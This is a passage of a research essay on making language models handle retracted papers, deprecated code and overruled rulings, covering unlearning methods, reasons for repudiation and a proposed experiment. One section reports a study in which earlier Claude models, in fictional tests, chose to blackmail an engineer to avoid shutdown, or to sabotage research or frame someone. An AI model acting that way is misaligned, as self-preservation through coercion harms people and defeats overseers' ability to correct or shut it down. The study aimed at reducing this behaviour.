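The difference between these tests matters for repudiated text. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, classify unlearning tasks by how much of the bad data is known and how regular it is. Random mislabelling has low regularity, so an error that nobody finds affects little beyond that one example. The white patch is highly regular, so a few remaining examples are enough to teach the model the whole pattern again.

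An overruled doctrine seems closer to the patch, and an isolated misprint closer to a random wrong label, much like Krestnikov's distinction between consistent and random errors. A model could therefore relearn "separate but equal" from a few dozen opinions that the developer missed, and apply it to cases that none of those opinions discuss.

#### Later methods

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on selective synaptic dampening for removing patterns like the white patch, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

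REM takes a different approach and works in four steps:

1. Add new, empty neurons to the model.
2. Unlearn the known bad examples in the original part.
3. Train again on all the data, while steering the bad examples into the new neurons.
4. Delete the new neurons.

The third step restores the model's general ability, and the fourth is meant to also remove bad data that nobody identified. The researchers multiplied accuracy on the corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones and averaged the results over many settings. REM scored 73.4, retraining scored 48.5 and doing nothing scored 31.7.

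A developer may not have the original training data at all. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, deal with this by making new examples of the same kind of error. They train the model on these examples briefly, which makes the error worse, and then move the parameters the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}} - \theta)$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the size of the correction. The method nearly eliminated the effect of hidden patches and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. For law, a developer might similarly write new opinions that apply the overruled doctrine, train on them and subtract the resulting change. It is less clear what a developer would write for fraudulent trials, which may have nothing in common except made-up data.

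Newatia and colleagues also corrected image classifiers after identifying only 10% of the bad data. Their method saves the direction of training on all the data at the end of the original run and compares it with the direction on the retained data alone. It then resets the parameters most closely tied to the difference. They tested it in language models on a simpler task, removing invented authors from TOFU. It worked when they removed 1% of the authors, but removing 5% or 10% damaged the model's other abilities.

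All of these successes with partly identified data are in image classification, where each image has one correct label. A retracted claim has no equivalent label, so before correcting a language model that learned it, researchers have to decide what a correct answer would be.

### Three things a developer might want to remove

"Unlearning a retracted claim" can mean three things. The table shows how a model should answer two questions about the supplement paper after each kind of unlearning succeeds.

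| Target | "What did the 2016 paper claim?" | "Does the supplement improve memory?" |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the claim | It doesn't know | It answers from other evidence, if it has any |
| Erase belief in the claim | That the supplement improves memory | It doesn't count the paper as good evidence |
| Replace the claim with its successor | It may or may not know | It gives the newer finding, but this paper has none |

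Privacy law requires *erasing the claim*, and SciUnlearn measures such erasure. The training objective lowers the probability of an answer without distinguishing between reporting a claim and endorsing it. If the forget set also contains the question "What did the paper claim?", training will suppress an accurate answer about the history of science.

*Erasing belief* leaves the model able to describe the claim but not to use it as a premise. This is closest to how human readers are expected to treat a retracted claim. A developer would have to test the model on related tasks as well as direct questions, as Slocum and colleagues did for false claims implanted by fine-tuning. The forget set could contain questions that treat the claim as true, and the retain set could contain questions about what the paper said. Training would be delicate because it would lower the probability of "the supplement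 improves memory" after one question and raise it after another. SciUnlearn doesn't test this approach, since its retain sets leave out the retracted claims.

*Replacing the claim* requires a new claim to put in its place. Researchers usually make the replacement with *model editing*, which changes a stored fact to one the developer supplies. Model editing suits `DataFrame.append`, whose replacement is known, although the edited model might then give the wrong advice to someone using pandas 1.3. For the supplement paper, the developer would have to invent a new claim.

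#### Recovering an earlier answer

Sometimes a model gave the right answer before it was trained on bad data, so removing the influence of that data might restore the answer. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RESTOR* with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They trained a language model on 3,000 passages containing false versions of the facts, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, then applied unlearning without giving the model the correct answers.

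Gradient ascent made the model forget the false answers but mostly didn't restore the true ones, whereas NPO restored them in most cases. NPO worked better for facts the original model had been confident about, and worse when the passages to be unlearned mixed the false facts with unrelated material. The two methods had scored about equally on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks tested only whether the model forgot and whether it kept its other abilities.

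This result is encouraging for false claims that displaced a well-known truth. But many retracted findings were new when they were published, so the model has no earlier answer to recover. In law, a model that unlearns an overruled doctrine might recover an even older rule. If the model learned the doctrine throughout pretraining, there is also no earlier version without it to go back to, unlike in the experiment.

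### When a user brings up the forgotten paper

Suppose a developer completely erases the supplement paper from a model. A user then writes that her father has found a 2016 trial in which 40 people took the supplement for 12 weeks and their recall scores rose by 18%, compared with 2% in the placebo group. She asks whether he should buy it.

The model now has only her description of a placebo-controlled trial with a large difference between the groups. Its answer may sensibly point out that the trial was small and that her father should check with a doctor. But it can't include the best reason to distrust the paper, which is that the journal retracted it in 2019 because the authors couldn't supply their raw data. Nothing in her description indicates the retraction, and the developer erased that information from the model along with the paper.

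Other kinds of forgetting don't help her much either. A model that learned to answer "False" might respond that the supplement doesn't work, which nobody has shown. A model trained to refuse might respond that it can't verify the information, which is true but would also be true of a sound trial that wasn't in its training data. She needs to know that this paper was retracted, and the model can tell her that only if it recognises the paper from her description.

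If the developer tries to erase the finding but keep the retraction, the model still has to retain most of the finding. It needs at least the supplement, the date and roughly what the trial found to match the retraction notice to the user's question.

Thelwall found that models often haven't learned about a paper's retraction, so for many papers, erasing the claim may not remove any warning. If a model has learned a retracted claim but not the retraction, erasing the claim at least stops it from recommending the supplement to people who never mention the trial. But the model still can't help the user whose father has already found the trial, unless a search tool looks up the paper's status.

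## Teaching models why something was repudiated

Suppose a model recognises the supplement trial that the user's father found, and warns her that the journal retracted it. How much the warning should matter to her depends on why. If the authors couldn't supply their raw data, the trial is no longer good evidence that the supplement works. If they left a colleague's name off the paper, the recall scores are as trustworthy as before.

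A model that has learned only the word "retracted" has to treat all retracted texts alike. The best argument for putting reasons in the training data is that the reason for a repudiation determines what should be rejected along with the text and what still holds.

### How far a repudiation reaches

The table pairs items that could carry the same bare label.

| Item | Reason for the repudiation | What falls | What survives |
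|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial A | The authors made up the data | The results, and pooled estimates that include them | The question, which is open again |
| Clinical trial B | The authors disputed who deserved credit | The list of authors | The results |
| `tempfile.mktemp` | It is insecure | Nearly every use, in any version | The need for temporary files |
| `assertEquals` | The maintainers preferred the name `assertEqual` | The old spelling | Everything the function did |
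| *Humphrey's Executor* | The Court rejected its reasoning | Job protection at one agency, and perhaps at similar ones | One narrow observation |
| *Booth v. Maryland* | The Court changed its mind on one point | A ban on one kind of evidence | A ban on another kind |

Both functions come from Python's standard library. `mktemp` returns an unused file name, and the program then creates the file itself. Between those two steps, another program can create a file with the same name and intercept whatever the first one writes. Code written before the deprecation was just as insecure, so targeting an old version of Python doesn't justify using `mktemp`, whereas targeting an old version of pandas can justify using `DataFrame.append`. A programmer can make the same mistake without `mktemp` by choosing a name in one step and creating the file in the next. None of this applies to `assertEquals`, which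 does exactly what its successor does.

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal because it considered their duties "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative" rather than executive. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a majority held that the FTC's main powers are all executive, including deciding cases in-house and suing on behalf of the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts at first applied *Humphrey's Executor* broadly to other multimember boards. The new reasoning therefore threatens protections that the 1935 case didn't concern. A model needs to have learned that reasoning, not just that the Court overruled the decision about the FTC, to infer that another board's protections may depend on its powers.

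*Booth* shows the opposite risk, following a reason too far. In 1987 the Supreme Court barred juries in death penalty cases from hearing evidence about the victim's character and the family's loss, or relatives' opinions about the crime, the defendant and the right sentence. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) lifted only the ban on evidence about character and loss. Oklahoma's highest criminal court later concluded that *Payne* had implicitly overruled the rest of *Booth* too. The Supreme Court corrected it in *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016), because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. So, at least in law, a model that learns why a text was repudiated still needs the scope field in the status record.

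### Evidence against a claim and evidence against its support

The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. In Pollock's standard example of undercutting, an object looks red, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance no longer counts as evidence that it is.

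Fabricated data undercut a trial's support for its claim, whereas a larger, honest trial that finds no benefit rebuts the claim itself. An authorship dispute does neither. Bayes' rule makes these differences exact, because it multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor thinks one food supplement in ten improves memory, and that a result like the 2016 trial's is eight times as likely if the supplement works. That result raises the odds that it works from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%. Suppose also that a null result in a larger trial is five times as likely if the supplement doesn't work.

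| What the doctor knows | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|
| Nothing about this supplement | 10% |
| The 2016 trial | 47% |
| The trial, retracted over authorship | 47% |
| The trial, retracted for fabricated data | 10% |
| The trial, still valid, and a larger null trial | 15% |
| The trial, retracted for fabricated data, and the larger null trial | 2% |

If the data were fabricated, the doctor's estimate returns to 10% rather than zero, because made-up data aren't evidence for or against the claim. A model that denies the claim after every retraction would be furthest from the truth in the authorship case.

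### Why courts overrule

Law doesn't fit Pollock's scheme completely, because the US Supreme Court can think a precedent wrong and still keep it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has said that overruling a constitutional precedent takes "strong grounds" beyond disagreement with its reasoning. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four factors that the majority weighed:

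- *Quality of reasoning.* The 1935 Court had relabelled executive functions with the prefix "quasi" and little further argument.
- *Consistency with other decisions.* Later cases had described the same FTC duties as executive, and the Court had repeatedly refused to extend the precedent.
- *Workability.* Lower courts had found the rule confusing.
- *Reliance.* Slaughter, the dismissed commissioner, argued that Congress had created agencies in reliance on the old rule. The majority replied that Congress couldn't rely on a power the Constitution didn't give it.

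Poor reasoning undercuts a decision, and conflict with sound later decisions comes close to rebutting it. Workability and reliance instead concern the practical consequences of keeping or abandoning a rule, whatever its merits. A model that learned "the Court overrules badly reasoned decisions" would expect far too many overrulings. It would also misinform a client about a badly reasoned precedent that survives because thousands of contracts depend on it.

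### What else a reason is good for

A model that knows why something failed might recognise the same defect elsewhere. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people rated a food in whole numbers from 1 to 7 and the average was 3.47. The ratings add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05, and 3.47 is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers turned this arithmetic into a check called the GRIM test. Critics used it on papers by Brian Wansink, whose retracted work ChatGPT was still recommending in 2026. A model might learn this check from a few worked explanations, but it wouldn't learn it from a thousand papers labelled "retracted".

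How much a model gains from learning why a text was repudiated depends on whether the defect is visible. The two-step mistake behind `mktemp` is visible in the code. But a careful fraudster invents averages that are mathematically possible, and from such a case the model can only learn to ask for the raw data. The model may also become suspicious of sound work. When Thelwall asked models to look for clear errors in valid articles, they reported errors in most of the articles.

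A warning is also more useful when it gives a reason, because "retracted" could mean anything from fraud to a printing error. If the user whose father found the trial knows that the authors couldn't supply their raw data, she can look for another trial whose authors did, and she can explain to her father why this one shouldn't persuade him.

Repudiated claims also resurface. A seller might cite a "2021 confirmation" that reanalyses the same missing data. A model that has learned what was wrong with the original claim can check where the new figures came from and recognize that the old objection still applies. If a different team later runs an honest trial and finds a benefit, the model can use the same knowledge to accept the result. A model that has learned only a "repudiated" label can't tell these cases apart, so it will either accept the seller's claim or reject the honest trial.

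The experiments with implanted false claims offer some indirect support. Slocum and colleagues' documents used and elaborated each false claim thousands of times in different settings, while the warnings mostly stated that the text was false. The warnings might have worked better if they had been developed as thoroughly as the claims, but nobody tested that.

### Why reasons may not work

The most practical objection is that the reason is often missing. Publishers' rules call for an explanation in every retraction notice, but for years the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* printed notices that reported only that the authors had withdrawn the article. In other notices, an "error in the data" may be a polite description of fraud. The Supreme Court's order on bus segregation in Montgomery contained almost no reasoning. Release notes often list a removed function without explaining the decision.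 Models have given wrong reasons for real retractions, so a developer who asks one to fill these gaps will probably get invented reasons. Recording "no reason given" is less satisfying but safer.

People also dispute the reasons for a repudiation, even when they agree that it happened. Nobody doubts that *Humphrey's Executor* is overruled. "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it," Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, in a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, a political encyclopedia. He also called the decision "a result in search of a rationale". But three justices dissented, and The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) calls Roberts's treatment of precedent "grossly misleading". Beginning an explanation with "The majority reasoned that" is more accurate than beginning with "*Humphrey's Executor* was badly reasoned because",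 and it avoids taking a side in that dispute. Attribution matters even more for abandoned moral views, since people rejected slavery for religious, political and economic reasons that weren't all consistent with each other.

Another drawback is that an explanation has to repeat the claim. Adding one to each of the 62 documents in the filtering example would put the claim into the corpus at least 62 more times, though always next to its rejection. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models partly absorbed definitions despite good reason to ignore them, so repetition could do some harm. But when Maini and colleagues added context to harmful web pages, the change was associated with safer behaviour.

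The hardest objection to answer is that a model may learn to recite a reason without using it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgements of particular cases. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) describes a result, repeated in 16 languages, in which ethical instructions in their prompts did not uniformly improve models' behaviour. These findings concern ethics, and the second concerns prompts rather than training, but a similar gap could arise with retractions. A model might correctly explain why a journal withdrew a supplement trial and still count that trial when it estimates how well the supplement works.

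### Evidence from training on ethical reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested something close to teaching reasons, though it dealt with the model's own conduct rather than repudiated text. In fictional dilemmas, earlier Claude models had sometimes chosen to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the study compared kinds of training data that might prevent this. It scored Claude Sonnet 4 on three sets of scenarios, which gave the model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

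| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | n/a | 22% |
| Good choices in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good choices with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every transcript in the second row showed an assistant turning down a temptation much like those in the test, yet the rate fell by only seven points. For the third row, the researchers generated the responses under extra instructions, for example to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, then removed the instructions before training. In the resulting transcripts, the assistant was more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice instead of just ignoring the temptation.

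In the last row, the user is the one who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant only advises them on how to think about the dilemma. Training on this data matched the result of training on test-like data, with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens. The model trained on it also misbehaved least in a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

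These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions could also have changed the tone, care and content of a response. One result suggests that the quality of the responses matters at least as much. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, its written statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. If the quality of explanations matters as much for retractions, adding a hurried sentence to each of 60,000 papers might achieve very little.

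Kutasov and colleagues also looked for recitation. They trained models on documents about the constitution, then tested how well the models remembered it, how they answered open questions and how often they chose blackmail. Models that remembered more also behaved better, and a large set of these documents combined with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the models, and even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This looks like partial recitation, in which the model has learned what the character believes without fully adopting those beliefs.

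Extending this result to repudiated text is a big leap, because Claude had presumably read a great deal about why blackmail is wrong before this training, and the new data may have taught it to apply what it knew. A model couldn't work out by reasoning alone that a particular trial's investigators were unable to produce their data. Explanations could teach a model how a defect bears on a claim, but the developer would still have to supply the facts about each item.

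Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments found the same narrowness when the training data resembled the test. Success on three sets of scenarios therefore shouldn't count as proof of a general method, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why their method worked.

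Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. To find out whether a model uses a reason, a developer therefore has to change the reason and see whether the answer changes, rather than just ask the model for its reason.

### ProgressGym and the direction of moral change

We might hope that a model could learn from history how moral views come to be abandoned, and apply that lesson to its own time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *ProgressGym*. They worried that models trained on present-day opinion would reinforce it, including its mistakes, and wanted methods that could learn from moral change.

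They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on each of nine centuries, which gave them 18 historical models. These stood in for the people of each century. To compare the models' values, they asked 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews and reduced the answers to 19 numbers per model. They then set three tasks for an AI assistant that learns from these stand-ins, one century at a time:

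- *PG-Follow* tests whether the assistant keeps up with values as they change.
- *PG-Predict* tests whether it comes close to values that appear only in later centuries.
- *PG-Coevolve* lets the assistant influence people as well. The researchers fine-tune the stand-ins on the assistant's output and measure whether this moves them towards later values.

They retrained the assistant either on the current century's preferences or on preferences predicted by continuing the recent trend. For example, if support for a practice had fallen from 60% to 40%, the predicted target might be 20%. They tried each approach with both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The table gives the best score for each combination, using the more complex of two trend formulas. Higher scores are better, and the columns have different scales.

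| Approach | PG-Follow | PG-Predict | PG-Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current values, RLHF | 4.3 | 23.3 | 38.6 |
| Trend, RLHF | 6.8 | 29.5 | Failed |
| Current values, DPO | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Trend, DPO | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

An assistant that made no predictions got the best score on the prediction task. Continuing the trend helped with RLHF on two tasks but broke the assistant's ability to follow instructions on the third. Qiu and colleagues call these results "merely exploratory".

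The historical models are also doubtful stand-ins. Their makers found that they reflected past values only to a limited degree, and almost all the text was in English. Even the "13th-century" model began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* points to evidence that modern knowledge leaks into models fine-tuned on old writing.

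More fundamentally, the scoring treats later values as better. Between 1890 and 1908, Southern US states took the vote away from most of the Black men who had gained it after the Civil War. The same scoring, applied decade by decade, would reward an assistant in 1880 for anticipating that change. To tell progress from regression, the assistant would need the arguments for and against each change, and none of the three tasks tests for those.

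No later ProgressGym scores seem to have changed this picture. The project's lead author turned to the worry behind it in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. There, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a loop in which an AI learns its opinions from its users, who then treat those opinions as independent evidence. With $N-1$ users, the group settles on a false belief when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

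where $\lambda_1$ is how much the AI trusts each user and $\lambda_2$ is how much each user trusts the AI. With 100 users, both values only have to exceed 0.1. In simulations, groups just below the threshold approached the truth, and every group just above it became confident of something false.

Users in this model misjudge their reasons for belief by counting the AI's agreement as new support, when it partly reflects their own opinions. In Pollock's terms, learning where the agreement came from would undercut that support. The researchers also found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of real users' messages after some releases of new GPT versions, which fits the hypothesis. But diversity rose in other cases, and this kind of data can't show that the loop caused the drops.

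### The missing experiment

Researchers don't yet seem to have tested whether explaining why a text was repudiated works better than labelling the text as repudiated or deleting it. A fair test would be to train the same model on three corpora that differ only in how they treat repudiated papers, functions and rulings.

| Corpus | Repudiated items | Extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Absent, with their notices and copies | Ordinary documents |
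| Labelled | Present, with status, scope and date | Neutral facts about the journal, library or court |
| Explained | Present, with the same labels | The reason, and what it does and doesn't affect |

Without the extra text, the explained corpus would mention each item more often, and researchers couldn't tell whether the reason or the repetition had helped. A fourth model trained on the untreated corpus would show whether any of the treatments helps enough to justify the effort. The models should have at least a billion parameters, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw little effect from reliability tags below that size. Each corpus also needs several training runs, since runs on the same corpus can differ by chance.

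The test should use both real and invented items. Real items include the messy notices and disputed reasons that models will encounter in practice. With invented items, researchers can control everything else, including what the model could have learned elsewhere.

#### Unseen items with the same defect

The models would assess items that appeared in none of the corpora. Researchers would test whether a model trained on explanations of `mktemp` can spot the two-step mistake in an unfamiliar library, and whether a model trained on impossible averages can find another in a new paper. Some fraud leaves no trace in the text, so it would be unfair to ask a model to detect it. The researchers would instead tell the model that the authors couldn't supply their data and ask which conclusions still stand.

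About 360 test items for each kind of defect would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, assuming the two models' answers are independent.

#### Accurate description of the old claim

The models would also have to state what each repudiated item claimed, held or did, without softening it or adding the correction to the claim. The model trained on the deleted corpus should do badly here. The comparison between the other two is more interesting because a model trained on many explanations of why a trial failed might wrongly report that the trial found nothing.

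#### False rejection of valid items

A model that rejects everything will catch every defective item, so the test needs plenty of valid items, including some that look suspicious. It should also include repudiated items whose content is still valid, such as the trial with the authorship dispute.

Even a low rate of false rejection can make most of a model's warnings wrong when few papers are defective. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers have a certain defect, and a model flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest. It gives 60 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so a reader would usually be right to ignore a warning.

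#### Swapping the reason

To find out whether the models use reasons or only recite them, researchers could write pairs of invented trials that are identical except for the cause of retraction. In each pair, one trial would be retracted because the authors made up the data and the other because they quarrelled over credit. The explained corpus would give these reasons, while the labelled corpus would mark both trials only as retracted. Without mentioning retraction, the researchers would then ask the models whether each supplement works, how a review should count each trial and whether a hospital should fund a follow-up. A model that uses the reasons should set aside the fabricated results and keep the others. If a model explains both retractions perfectly but gives the same advice about both supplements, it has only memorised the explanations.
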